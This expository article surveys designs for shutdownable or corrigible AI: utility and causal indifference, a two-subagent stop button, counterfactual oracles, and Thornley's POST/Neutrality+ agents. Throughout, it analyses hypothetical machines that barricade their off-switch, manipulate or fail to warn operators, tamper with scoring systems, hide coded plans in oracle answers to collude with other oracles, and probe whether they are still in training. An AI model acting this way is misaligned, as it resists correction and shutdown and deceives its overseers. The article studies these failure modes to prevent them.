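Utility indifference conditions on the instruction, which is why the machine with the risky project gained from the arm, whereas causal indifference intervenes on the instruction, so the arm adds nothing. Conditioning is also undefined when a policy makes an instruction impossible. Carey and Everitt therefore have to assume, in their proof about utility indifference, that every instruction has a nonzero probability under every policy. Their proof about causal indifference doesn't need this assumption.

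Carey and Everitt class causal indifference as a path-specific objective, a kind of goal they credit to Farquhar and colleagues (2022). A decision can affect a machine's reward by several routes through a causal diagram. The machine's first decision might change the instruction, and so whether it has to shut down, or it might change how well the work goes under either instruction. A path-specific objective counts some of these routes and blocks the rest. Causal indifference blocks the route from the first decision to the instruction and instead draws the instruction from a fixed distribution over both options. Carey and Everitt's diagram of utility indifference blocks the same route but fixes the instruction at "carry on", though it leaves out the trouble with the arm. Holtman's redrawn arrows block a later route, from tomorrow's terminal to the reward.

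### Which design fails where

Carey and Everitt judge these methods by three requirements:

- Obedience: the machine would shut down if the human told it to, or P(shutdown | do(H = 0)) = 1.
- Vigilance: the human asks for shutdown whenever, as far as he can tell, letting the machine continue would be worse for him.
- Caution: shutting the machine down would not leave the human worse off than some neutral level. Without this requirement, a machine could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

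They prove that a machine meeting all three leaves the human's expected utility at or above the neutral level. Causal indifference produces such a machine if some obedient policy exists and if the policies it favours are cautious and keep the human vigilant. Utility indifference requires more, namely that the machine can still obey the instruction no matter what it did beforehand. A machine that has built unstoppable helpers can't. Even then, the proof covers only instructions that people actually give, so the machine might ignore an order that the human would never have given before his wishes changed.

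The weakest point of both proofs is the assumption that a machine with no interest in the instruction will leave the human vigilant. Suppose the harbour machine notices a crack in its crane, and the owner would stop the work if he knew. Under causal indifference, both instructions keep their set weights whether he knows or not. Warning him would take a minute and gain the machine nothing, so it doesn't warn him.

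The machine may also deceive its operator, as in Carey and Everitt's example of the manipulated operator. In that example, the machine gains from manipulation whatever the instruction turns out to be, so it would still gain even if it could not benefit from influencing the instruction.

The designs therefore have different faults:

| Design | Equipment needed only for shutdown | Does the machine keep the human informed? | Machines it builds |
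|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Unprotected | No incentive | May ignore the button |
| Causal indifference | Protected, except for whatever delivers the instruction | No incentive | Built to obey |
| Counterfactual planning with a stop button | Unprotected | No incentive | May ignore the button |

The exception in the second row follows from where the intervention takes place. The machine plans as if the instruction had already reached it, so it protects everything it needs to obey. It has no reason to protect the button, because in its planning world the instruction arrives whether or not the button exists.

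Carey and Everitt propose making the three requirements hard constraints on whatever the machine maximises. This works by definition if some policy can satisfy all three. But vigilance and caution depend on what is really good for the human, and a designer who could write that down could have the machine maximise it directly. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan, or penalties for large and irreversible effects.

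A designer could also avoid deliberate falsehoods and have the machine learn what the human wants. Carey and Everitt show how this fails when the machine's model is wrong by accident. In their example, an operator wants one of three things and reports which, and the machine can tamper with him for a small gain. In one model the tampering shifts his report by one place, and in another it has no effect. A machine that favours the right model tampers, corrects for any effect on the report and scores slightly more than 2/3 on average. If it favours the wrong model, it scores −2/3. Leaving him alone and doing what he says scores 2/3 whichever model is right.

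### Bad bets and dead buttons

Causal indifference has two more faults, which gave Taylor's post its title. First, the machine accepts bad bets, because it plans as if whether the button goes down were unrelated to whether anyone wants to press it. Suppose a trader offers it a bet that applies whenever the owner pushes the button. The machine pays 1 if the button goes down and receives 2 if it doesn't. If the machine gives both outcomes equal weight and values money the same under both goals, it values the bet at 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and accepts. In reality, the button nearly always goes down when the owner pushes it, so the machine loses 1 nearly every time.

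The second problem is that people may resist when a button fails. In some of the cases where the machine plans for "no press", the owner has pushed the button and found that it didn't work. He will then try something else, such as a bomb, and the machine would lose the value of its task. It therefore prefers policies that stop him from trying, for example by manipulating him. Christiano had much the same worry about Armstrong's explosives. Taylor thinks that telling the owner never to use bombs would be an unreliable remedy.

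Both faults arise because the machine ignores nearly everything that is likely to happen. Taylor thought a method that didn't rely on causal counterfactuals would be better, but was unsure whether one existed.

### Two subagents with opposite assumptions

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) keeps the two interventions but divides them between two subagents inside one machine. The first subagent cares about the task, with utility u₁, and the second about shutting down, with utility u₂. They maximise

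- first subagent: E(u₁ | do(button unpressed), observations)
- second subagent: E(u₂ | do(button pressed), observations)

At every step both have to agree on what the machine does. If either vetoes an action, the machine takes a default action instead, such as doing nothing.

Suppose the machine is about to write software for heavy machinery, and doing nothing is worth 0 to both subagents. Without a stop command, the software is worth 10 to the first subagent. It is worth −1,000 to the second, which is certain that someone will press the button, so the second vetoes it. With the command, the software is worth 9.99 to the first and 0 to the second, so neither has a reason to object. They can also agree that the first will decide what to do while the button is unpressed and the second once it is pressed, since neither expects to lose anything by this.

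The balance depends on the default, which is to do nothing. If the second subagent even slightly preferred doing nothing to every other option, it would veto every action, so its utility function has to rank at least one action above the default.

Readers of the proposal pointed out that the second subagent doesn't protect the button, since it expects a press even if the button is gone. The hope is that the first subagent won't bother to remove a button that it expects nobody to press. One reader also worried that the machine would copy itself without the wiring that carries the button's signal. The reply was that each subagent expects the button to be in the state that favours it, so a faulty reading could only harm it, and both will want the wiring to work.

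Another reader suggested that the second subagent would veto any investment, because it is sure that the machine will shut down before the investment yields a return. The reply was that the first subagent's losses and gains need not matter to the second, so whether the second vetoes investments depends on how the designer writes u₂. Each subagent might also use its veto as a threat, refusing everything until it gets a larger share. One might also try to destroy the other, though the proposal assumes that neither will.

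The machine takes the same kind of bad bets as Taylor's. One suggested fix was to add a third subagent with an accurate model. It would only bet against the others, which would correct the odds on which the whole machine acts. Nobody knew whether this would bring back a motive to influence the button.

In the simplest version, the button can be pressed at only one time. To cover more times, the designer can add a subagent for each time the button could first be pressed. One commenter doubted that this could scale to detailed control of a machine, which would need a subagent for each of a vast number of possible requests. If 100 subagents each vetoed 5% of plans independently, fewer than one plan in 100 would survive. But subagents for neighbouring moments would have nearly the same goals, so they would mostly veto the same plans.

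After the button is actually pressed, the first subagent sees this but still has to plan as if it were unpressed. A commenter asked how it could keep working in a world that it believes to be contradictory. The intervention applies to the subagent's planning and doesn't change its beliefs, as in Holtman's design, which partly answers the question. But Holtman's planner starts again each time from the latest facts, whereas this subagent has to keep overriding a fact that it can see.

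### Training with an artificial button

All these designs need a planning model that the designer can edit. Holtman says a designer could in theory train a machine without such a model to act as a counterfactual planner would, but warns that the training might take too long to be practical.

*Stop button* bases a machine's goal on two counterfactual cases, one in which a human tries to press the button and one in which no human ever does. Fixing what people try to do, instead of what the button does, avoids Taylor's second problem. In the case where the machine carries on, nobody tries to press the button, so nobody finds that it doesn't work and uses a bomb instead. A later post by the same author, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, explains how to put this into practice by training the AI across different human behaviours that the experimenters impose, so that it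 learns to take people's wishes into account without learning to influence them.

The later post also reports an objection from a commenter called So8res. During training, whether people try to stop the machine doesn't depend on how it behaves, but in the real world an owner who sees it wrecking the quay will try to stop it for that reason. Good behaviour in training is therefore weak evidence of how the machine will behave in use.

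The difficulty may be worse for a more capable machine. If it has learned from other data that alarming people makes them act, it will find the people in training very strange. It also has a reason to investigate, since its goal depends on which of the two cases it is in. It could do something frightening and watch whether anyone reaches for the button. If people stay calm, the machine can conclude that someone is controlling their behaviour. The first time they react normally, it can conclude that training is over. Its designers have no evidence about what it will do after that.

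A machine with a stop button may not have to behave well in this unfamiliar situation for long, because it should shut down soon after somebody tries to stop it. This depends on the machine treating that attempt as the kind of instruction it learned to obey. One commenter on the two-subagent proposal described a similar problem as one of the central ones still open, namely how to build an agent that doesn't override the false beliefs its designer gave it.

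## Oracles that answer as if nobody will read the answer

An oracle only answers questions, so it can't act directly, but it can still change the world because people act on its answers. Armstrong's early suggestion was to make the oracle indifferent to whether a random process erased its answer. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) developed this into a full design, the counterfactual oracle, whose conditional goal rewards it only if nobody reads its answer.

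The worst-case assumption about the oracle's abilities is that at least one of its possible answers would persuade its readers to release it, and that release would bring it the largest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would then give that answer whatever question it was asked.

### From the question to the reward

The question must concern a quantity F that a machine can check later, such as a company's profit next year. One round, called an episode, has five steps:

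1. People put the question to the oracle, which runs on an isolated computer.
2. The oracle gives its answer, a number o.
3. A random device decides whether to erase the answer. Say it does so one time in a hundred. The oracle can neither influence nor foresee the result.
4. If the device spares the answer, the oracle receives 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
5. If the device erases the answer, nobody ever sees it. An automatic system keeps a hidden copy, waits for the year to end, looks up the profit and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

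The reward is therefore

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if the device erases the answer and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is highest when the oracle answers with the expected value of F. Minus the squared error is one such rule, because

E[(F − o)²] = Var(F) + (E(F) − o)²

and the oracle controls only the last term. (The variance, Var(F), measures how unpredictable F is.) Since only erased answers count, the best answer is E(F | E), the expected value of F given erasure. An answer that talked its readers into releasing the oracle would earn nothing. As with other conditional goals, the 0 in step 4 could be any other constant, as long as the oracle can't affect the device.

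The oracle knows that people will probably read its answer, but it acts as if it believed they won't. Conditioning on the answer being erased gives the same result as intervening to erase it, because the outcome of the device that controls erasure is not evidence about anything else. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design with two linked copies of the world, in which the oracle's reward depends only on the copy where nobody reads the answer.

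### A forecast that changes the profit

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. With no published forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. A published forecast influenced investors and customers, and the profit became 0.7 times what it would have been plus 0.6 times the forecast. For a company that would have made 6, this gives:

| Forecast that people read | Profit that follows |
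|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 7.8 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 20 | 16.2 |

A predictor rewarded for what happens after its prediction is published will look for a self-confirming prediction, one that comes true once people know it. In this example, that prediction is 10.5, the solution of o = 4.2 + 0.6o. The counterfactual oracle answers 6. In the experiment, its error fell to zero when its answers were erased, but not when they were published. According to the formula, publishing a forecast of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8, which is 30% higher than the forecast.

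The self-confirming forecast is accurate, but it may reveal little about the company. Suppose buyers always pay 1 more than the published price forecast, up to a limit of 200. Then 200 is the only forecast that comes true, whether the price would have been 10 or 190 without a forecast.

Several forecasts may also be self-confirming, which leaves the predictor to choose among them. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, describe an event that would have an 80% chance if the oracle announced 80%, and a 30% chance if it announced 30%. The expected squared errors are 0.16 and 0.21, so an oracle that minimises its expected squared error announces 80%, even if the event is a bank failure. They fear that a powerful oracle would steer events towards whatever is easiest to predict, and that everybody may be dead in the most predictable worlds.

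### What readers can do with the answer

A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it is most useful to people who want to prevent what it predicts. Holtman points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions of this kind. For example, a counterfactual oracle can warn of a fire in the harbour warehouse, and the owner can then move the fuel. If an ordinary predictor gave the same warning, it would be wrong, because the owner would read it and prevent the fire.

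The forecast is useless to readers whose reactions decide the result. If the oracle predicts that the coast road will be empty and every driver reads this, the road will be jammed. A single reader can sometimes correct for the others' reactions. An investor who knows the profit formula can correct the oracle's forecast of 6 to 7.8, provided he keeps the correction to himself. If all investors make the same correction and react to 7.8, the profit will be 8.88. If they all correct again and react to 8.88, it will be about 9.53, and further corrections will bring it closer to 10.5, the self-confirming value that the design was supposed to avoid.

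Other questions have an answer in the unread case only if people arrange for one. Asking whether a medical treatment works is informative only if people test it after an erasure. In *Contest*, a 2019 forum post, Armstrong offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions and gave an example of such an arrangement. Funders choosing among a million AI safety projects promise to fund two random teams for a year after an erasure and compare them. They then ask the oracle which team would most consistently beat its rival. They will rarely have to keep the promise, but without it the question would have no answer that a machine could score.

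### Erasure as selection for training

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, argues that the design is a form of supervised learning, in which a program improves by comparing its outputs with correct answers that someone supplies. A counterfactual oracle built this way never stops learning, and erasure means that the device has selected an episode for training.

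The random selection matters because a program trained on a fixed set of examples may meet different conditions in use. If the selection happens after the oracle has answered, and the oracle cannot predict which episodes will be selected, then it cannot tell training episodes from the others. Dai takes this argument from Christiano. The correct answers must also come from a process that the oracle's output cannot influence, so people must not see the output before the episode ends.

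On this view, a program that learns only from scored answers needs real erasures. Old records are also free of its influence, but Rubi and Johannes observe that it can't learn from them whether to predict the actual future or one in which nobody reads its answer, because both rules fit the records equally well. A real erasure distinguishes the two rules, because an oracle that answered 10.5 would be wrong by 4.5. But learning from erasures is slow. If the device erases one answer in a hundred, collecting 500 training examples takes about 50,000 questions. A designer could train the oracle on old records first and then use erasures to correct it.

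Holtman avoids losing answers by making erasures happen only in the planning world, so people can read every real answer. This suits a machine with a planning model that its designer can edit. But the machine gets no feedback on its predictions about the unread case, since that case never occurs.

### Asking again, and asking someone else

People who lose an answer will still want it, so Rubi and Johannes expect them to ask the same question again in different words. Suppose they do this about the company that would have made 6, and the second answer, also 6, is not erased. The profit is then 7.8, and the automatic system scores the first answer against that figure. The oracle learns to give 7.8 as its first answer, although that answer is scored only if nobody reads it. If people were willing to ask a third time, the best first answer would rise to nearly 8.88. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore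 forbid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure.

An owner can't enforce this rule on other people's oracles. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own answer but expects people to read the other's. If investors in the fictional company react to whatever forecast they can see, each oracle's best answer is about 4.2 plus 0.6 times the other's. Both answers can satisfy this only when each is about 10.5, or 10.4 after allowing for the 1% chance that the other answer is erased too. This is almost exactly the forecast that each oracle would have avoided if it were the only one.

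A commenter on Dai's post raised the same problem and mentioned that having all the oracles use the same random number would fix it. Their answers would then disappear together, and each would go back to predicting 6. But rival companies would have to cooperate, and one that stayed out would spoil the arrangement for the rest.

The alternative is to change what the oracle supposes. If it supposes that it doesn't exist, it may predict that people will build another oracle, whose answers it then has to predict too. Supposing that no oracle could exist removes this problem, but Rubi and Johannes think such a world may be too different from ours to be informative. They also don't know how to train for it. A reader suggested supposing that oracles exist but that nobody can ever read their answers. People in that world would have no reason to build a second one.

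Rubi and Johannes also suggest supposing that a much simpler oracle with fixed answers has replaced the real one. If the simple oracle always predicted 6 for the company, the real one would answer 7.8. That figure is for a world with a published forecast, which is closer to the readers' own, and the real oracle still doesn't search for a forecast that confirms itself.

### Deals between oracles

Two very capable oracles might help each other even if they answered unrelated questions. Suppose each question is so hard that an honest answer has an expected squared error of 100. With a 1% chance of erasure, each oracle expects to lose 1 point. Now suppose each oracle hides a plan in the last digits of its answer, and the plan leads readers to build a machine that makes the other oracle's forecast come true. An oracle then loses points only if the device erases both answers, so its expected loss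 falls to about 0.01.

An oracle's plan works only if people read it, and the oracle's reward is then 0 regardless, so neither oracle benefits from its own plan. An oracle that considers only the effects of its answer therefore has no reason to include a plan, but one that treats its choice as evidence of what a similar oracle will choose does, much as an evidential decision theorist has a reason to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Rubi and Johannes call such oracles acausal and consider them more dangerous, partly because they could cooperate in this way with their own past and future copies.

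Making one's own oracle reason causally may not be enough. The other oracle could plan a machine that rewards only answers containing a plan in return, and a causal oracle that foresaw this would comply. A shared erasure would remove the benefit, since neither answer would be read when the other counted, but the oracles would have to be sure that no others existed. Another option is to have the oracle first predict what other oracles would do if it gave some dull default answer, then treat that behaviour as fixed when it chooses its real answer. The other oracle then gains nothing by making its offer.

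### Goals that last longer than a question

The design also assumes that the oracle tries to minimize its error only in the present episode, a property called myopia. Suppose it also tries to minimize its error on tomorrow's question, which will have an expected squared error of 100 if it is hard and 0 if it is easy. By shifting today's forecast by 5, the oracle can induce its readers to ask the easy one. The shift raises today's expected penalty by 0.01 × 25 = 0.25, because the forecast counts only after an erasure, which happens 1% of the time. But people read the forecast the other 99% of the time, and tomorrow's forecast also has a 1% chance of counting, so the shift lowers tomorrow's expected penalty by 0.99 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.99. The oracle therefore gains by manipulating its readers, whose response today affects an answer that may count tomorrow.

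Shutting the oracle down after each answer doesn't by itself make it myopic, since a later copy will face similar questions. In the comments on Dai's post, people disagreed about whether training makes it myopic. Ofer described a training method that completely scrambles a program whenever it fails and leaves it unchanged whenever it succeeds. After long enough, the surviving program will probably be one that arranges its own future successes. Dai replied that the usual method, gradient descent, makes small changes that reduce the error in the current episode, and so should remove any tendency to sacrifice that episode for later ones. Ofer accepted this. Another commenter still thought that a program might care about later episodes because such goals are simpler or more natural. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* says that current methods cannot guarantee myopia or test for it, though one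 of its authors considers myopia more likely than not.

Episodes can affect each other even if every oracle is myopic. One entrant in the *Contest* suggested that people promise to write the most useful message they can to their past selves a week after an erasure. The oracle would predict this message, which might contain scientific papers or the locations of disasters. But if people consulted other oracles during that week, the message could include news from the week after, and a chain of such messages could extend decades ahead. The entrant warned that a hostile AI that arose anywhere along the chain could write one of the messages and so influence the present.

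A partial remedy that came out of the discussion is for people to stop using oracles after an erasure for as long as the erased forecast runs, with insurance against erasures covering the cost. The week the oracle predicts then contains no answers from other oracles, so the chain has only one link. A hostile AI that arose during that week could still write the message.

### What counts as unread

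A designer wants the oracle's reward to depend on whether its answer influences anyone, but the device can record only whether it erased the answer. If a technician reads the hidden copy while repairing the scoring system, the answer still counts as erased. The oracle then has a reason to write for the technician, who may be its only reader in the cases that determine its reward.

Even if nobody reads an oracle's answer, the scoring system still receives it. Dai at first thought that an oracle couldn't cheat if its answer went only to a secure program that measured the distance between two numbers. Alex Turner objected that the program runs on a physical machine, which a clever enough oracle might tamper with. Dai then conceded that training could not distinguish an oracle that tries to be accurate from one that tries to get a good score, since the two behave alike until there is a chance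 to cheat.

Even an oracle that really tried to be accurate might break out and change the company's profit to match its forecast. Dai concluded that designers need an oracle that tries to be accurate while acting as if it had no influence on the truth, even when it does. He called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and wasn't sure training could produce one.

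## Preferences that ignore how likely each branch is

An oracle with a conditional goal cares only about what happens in one branch. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes an agent that cares about every branch but ignores how likely each one is. Here, the branches are the times at which people might shut the agent down.

The design responds to an earlier theorem of Thornley's, which Thorstad sets out. Suppose an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, stop people from pressing it, or press it itself. Under six assumptions about how the agent chooses, it will reliably prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed, and reliably cause one if it prefers what it expects to get after a press. Armstrong's compensation term keeps the two prospects equal in value, whereas Thornley would train the agent not to rank them at all.

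### No preference about length

A trajectory is everything that happens to an agent until its shutdown, and its length is the time until then. Thornley wants agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST:

- The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
- The agent has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

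He defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X, and it lacks a preference if it picks at random.

Suppose the harbour machine's goal is now to unload crates, and the owner will switch it off after either one day or two. Under POST, the machine prefers 11 crates in one day to 10, and 21 crates in two days to 20. But it picks at random between 10 crates in one day and 20 crates in two.

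The machine's lack of preference differs from ordinary indifference because it can persist when one option improves. Someone indifferent between tea and coffee will take the tea if it comes with a biscuit, but this machine will still pick at random if the one-day trajectory improves from 10 crates to 11. Decision theorists call preferences with such gaps incomplete. POST makes the gaps unavoidable, because a machine indifferent between 20 crates in two days and both of the one-day results would have to be indifferent between 10 crates and 11, and this machine prefers 11.

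Thornley argues that a competent agent will never face a choice between a short trajectory and a long one in the real world, so a machine that would pick at random between them need not resist shutdown half the time. Whatever the machine does, its owner might or might not switch it off tonight. If the machine gave either possibility a probability of exactly 0, no later evidence could raise that probability. So it always chooses between lotteries, which spread probability over several trajectories, and all its options give some chance to the same trajectory lengths. POST doesn't directly cover such choices, and Thornley needs further conditions to cover them.

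### From POST to Neutrality+

Thornley first shows that the agent has no preference between two lotteries unless exactly the same lengths are possible under both. If the lotteries have no possible length in common, this follows from the principle that an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second.

If the lotteries share only some lengths, he argues by contradiction. An agent with a preference between any two such lotteries should also prefer a lottery that gives a better result in most cases and a worse one in none. Thornley builds a ring of six lotteries over three equally likely states. Each one gives a better result than the next in two of the states, and a result of a different length in the third. The agent would therefore prefer each lottery to the next all the way round the ring, which no competent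 agent does. (If two states out of three seem too few, the same construction works with more.)

The next condition is that an agent with no preference among several results won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. Thornley's example is a shop that gives away an ice cream and spins a wheel to decide the flavour. The seller will bias the wheel for a dollar, but a customer with no preference among the flavours keeps the dollar. Applying this condition to lengths gives a result he calls Neutrality. If lotteries X and Y give some chance to the same lengths, and X is at least as good as Y given every length and better given at least one, the agent chooses X, regardless of how likely each lottery makes each length.

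Neutrality gives no answer when one option is better for a short trajectory and the other for a long one. Neutrality+ fills that gap. Write u_l(X_l) for the expected utility of X given length l. The agent chooses X over Y whenever

Σ u_l(X_l) > Σ u_l(Y_l)

where the sums run over the possible lengths. An ordinary maximiser of expected utility would multiply each term by P(l | X), the probability of that length given the option. A Neutrality+ agent leaves the probabilities out.

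Adding utilities across lengths requires a common unit, and Thornley borrows a method from Frank Ramsey to set one. Suppose a fair coin toss determines whether the machine runs for one day or two. If the machine is indifferent between an extra crate in the one-day case and an extra crate in the two-day case, the crate has the same utility in both. The designer can train the machine to accept this exchange rate or a different one.

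The harbour machine can illustrate the proof. Write (10, 20) for an option that yields 10 crates if the machine runs for one day and 20 in total if it runs for two. Neutrality+ says that the machine chooses (0, 35) over (10, 20), since 35 is more than 30. Neutrality alone cannot show this, but three steps can:

1. The machine prefers (0, 35) to (0, 33) by Neutrality, whatever the odds of each length. Let the (0, 33) lottery have even odds.
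2. Move 11 crates from the two-day case to the one-day case, which gives (11, 22). At even odds, the machine is indifferent to this exchange.
3. The machine prefers (11, 22) to (10, 20) by Neutrality, again whatever the odds.

Transitivity joins the steps. The general proof makes many small exchanges of this kind, and also assumes that replacing part of a lottery with something equally good leaves the whole lottery equally good. The real odds stop mattering in the first and last steps, because Neutrality lets the agent compare lotteries with different odds as though the odds were the same.

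### One day or two

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the owner will switch the machine off after the first day. The machine can give up one crate to spend an hour barricading the switch, which reduces that chance to 10%.

| | Crates if it runs one day | Crates if it runs two days | Chance of a second day | Expected crates | Sum used by Neutrality+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 20 | 10% | 11 | 30 |
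| Barricade the switch | 9 | 19 | 90% | 18 | 28 |

An ordinary maximiser barricades the switch, but the POST machine leaves it alone. Building the barricade would mean one fewer crate whether the machine runs for one day or two, and the machine gives no weight to the extra chance of a second day. Thornley's own paperclip example has the same form. He argues that resisting shutdown nearly always takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goal, so a neutral agent will nearly always allow shutdown.

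Thornley admits an exception for accidents. A machine might build a factory on top of its shutdown button because the site is convenient, so he proposes having several independent ways to shut it down. An agent may also build helpers, but he argues that exact copies would be neutral too, and that making capable helpers that aren't neutral would be harder for the agent and easier for people to notice.

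Thorstad notes that some responses to the earlier theorem reject its last assumption, that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with its button. A designer could try to make the agent dislike interfering. Thornley doubts that training could make this aversion strong and general enough by itself. But even a weak aversion would give a neutral agent another reason not to resist.

Ignoring the odds can also make the machine unload fewer crates on average. Suppose it can either unload 10 crates each day or spend the first day building a hoist, which means unloading nothing that day and 35 crates on the second. If the chance of a second day is only 1%, the hoist yields 0.35 crates on average and ordinary unloading yields 10.1. The machine still builds the hoist, because it adds the totals for the one-day and two-day branches without weighting them by probability, and 0 + 35 is more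 than 10 + 20.

Thornley uses a similar choice to show that his agents can be useful. An agent can add $1 to its user's account now, or $3 at the next step if it is still running. It chooses the $3, which is sensible in his example because the chance of an early shutdown is only 1%. But it would make the same choice if that chance were 99%. Thornley criticises Armstrong's and Holtman's agents for making long-term investments even when people are likely to shut them down first, and his own agent can do the same.

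The designer can prevent this by changing the exchange rate between lengths, much as he could weight the no-ship branch earlier. If a crate in the two-day case counts for only 1/99 as much as one in the one-day case, the machine doesn't build the hoist. But the rate stays the same even if a second day becomes almost certain, and the machine then won't build a hoist when it should.

The agent may also be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, it can earn $1 honestly, with a 1% chance of being shut down before the next step, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of being shut down. If it is still running at the next step, it earns another $100 either way. Honest work earns $100 on average and theft earns $3, but the agent steals because theft pays a dollar more whether or not it is shut down. Thornley replies that people can then shut it down and retrain it to care about not stealing. This is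 an advantage over an agent that resists shutdown, but retraining helps only with harm that people notice and can tolerate once.

### The false belief it resembles

Thornley says his agents behave like expected utility maximisers that are certain they can't affect when people shut them down. He suggests imagining that you were certain you couldn't change your chance of dying at any moment. You would still make long-term plans, but you wouldn't use any resources to try to live longer.

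Thornley's agent needs no such false belief. It can know exactly how much a barricade would help, because it doesn't care about the difference. He counts this as an advantage, since it avoids the difficulties of implanting a belief. An agent certain that shutdown is impossible might, like the Kennedy agent, distort its other beliefs to fit, for example by inventing new laws of physics.

The comparison fails when the machine gets news about its shutdown. Suppose the owner announces in the morning that he will switch the machine off tonight. A machine that only believed it couldn't affect its shutdown would accept this and stop building the hoist. The Neutrality+ machine would believe the announcement just as firmly but keep building, because its score doesn't depend on the odds of a second day. A machine with the false belief would behave identically only if it also assigned fixed odds to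 every shutdown time and no evidence could change them. The harbour agent whose utilities the designer multiplied by 99 differs from the Neutrality+ machine because a radio message still changed the odds it acted on.

Thornley's agent improves on one that acts as if it were certain to keep running. It gives weight to both early and late shutdown, so it has some reason to leave things in order for either. This helps the owner only if the agent's goal covers what happens after it stops.

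### Whether the length is evidence

The term u_l(X_l) is a conditional expectation, so an agent that supposes it runs for two days can also draw conclusions about why.

Suppose heavy cargo will arrive on the second day. The machine would unload 16 crates that day if its motors are strong and 4 if they are weak, and it thinks these are equally likely. If it leaves the switch alone, getting a second day depends only on the owner's mood and is no evidence about the motors, so the machine expects 10 crates that day and the sum is still 30. If it barricades the switch, it can hold off the owner only if its motors are strong. Getting a second day would then mean that the motors are strong, so the machine expects 9 + 16 = 25 crates given two days. The sum is 9 + 25 = 34, so the machine barricades the switch.

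If an intervention set the length to two days, the odds on the motors would stay even. The barricade would then score 9 + 19 = 28, and the machine would leave the switch alone. Thornley discusses a case like this, in which surviving is evidence of the agent's power, and accepts that Neutrality doesn't rule out resistance there. He adds that causal decision theory would not help, because the agent draws conclusions from the length and not from its own act.

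He expects such cases to cause little trouble. An agent that allows shutdown and is still running the next day learns that people are content to let it work, which may be better news than learning that it is strong. The evidence also matters less once the agent knows its own strength, while the drawbacks of resisting remain. And if surviving after a serious effort to resist suggests power, surviving after a token effort suggests even more, so the agent would make only token efforts and nearly always fail. This last argument doesn't hold when the token effort is a barricade too flimsy to stop anyone, because an agent still running the next day would learn only that its owner never tried to switch it off.

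An agent can also create such evidence by managing the news, as the machine with the arm did. In Thornley's example, an agent earns $1 on each of two days, and its third day depends on a coin toss. If the toss goes badly, it works the third day for nothing. If the toss goes well, it would earn $3, but people will probably shut it down first. The agent can build a robot in advance that resists shutdown only if the toss goes well.

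| | Bad toss, three days | Good toss, shutdown after two days | Good toss, three days | Expected earnings given three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 50% | 40% | 10% | $2.50 |
| Robot | 50% | 10% | 40% | $3.33 |

Given two days, the agent earns $2 with or without the robot, so it builds the robot if this costs nothing. If the agent intervened on the length instead, the toss would still have even odds and both plans would score $3.50. But a designer who wanted the agent to intervene would have to control how it models the causes of its shutdown, and intervening can lead to bad bets, as it did for Taylor's machine. POST is a pattern of choices, so a trainer can reward it directly.

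Thornley relies mainly on cost. If the robot costs $1, the agent won't build it. With his figures and equal weight on both lengths, the agent builds the robot only if it costs less than about 42 cents. He also points out that the agent has to commit itself before the toss, because afterwards it won't pay anything to resist. If commitments take few resources, he expects the agent to choose the one that takes the fewest, which people can probably see easily. The agent may be most tempted to commit to shutting itself down unless the news is excellent, which would be safe but would make it of little use to its owner.

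### Exploiting an agent with gaps in its preferences

Critics of incomplete preferences argue that traders can exploit an agent that has them. Suppose the agent is guaranteed 21 crates in two days. A trader offers to exchange this for 10 crates in one day, and the agent may accept, since it has no preference between the two. The trader then offers 20 crates in two days for those 10, and the agent may accept again. It would then have one crate fewer than it started with, due on the same day.

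Thornley's result rules out this trade in the real world. The agent can never be certain how long it will run before shutdown, so it always chooses between lotteries that give some chance to the same lengths, and Neutrality+ ranks all such lotteries with finitely many possible lengths. Gaps in the agent's preferences appear only in training, where the agent learns from them to ignore the odds of shutdown.

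A different trade is still possible, in which someone sells the agent the robot for 40 cents before the coin toss. After the toss, the robot's only effect would be to change the odds of shutdown, so the agent would sell it back for a cent and end up 39 cents poorer whichever way the coin landed. An agent that foresaw this would refuse to buy the robot unless it could bind itself not to sell.

The underlying fault is that neutral agents violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which says that mixing two options with the same third option shouldn't reverse a preference between them. Thornley worries less about the lost money than about the possibility that the agent might avoid exploitation by changing its own preferences to ones that favour resisting shutdown. As with the robot, he argues that changing its preferences would be difficult and take a lot of resources, that the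 easiest way would probably be obvious to people, and that the agent could gain nearly as much by arranging to shut itself down after all but the best news.

### Training agents to choose their length at random

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training can produce such preferences. The experiments used a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves from square to square and collects coins. Simple agents trained on a single board learned to vary the length of their runs at random and to collect coins well at each length.

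Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, moved on to neural networks and boards that the agents hadn't seen before. On one board, the agent has two moves before shutdown, enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it steps on a button, it gets an extra move and can reach a coin worth 4. An agent with an ordinary reward always presses the button. The new scheme has the agent play the same board 32 times in a row and pays it, for each coin,

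reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

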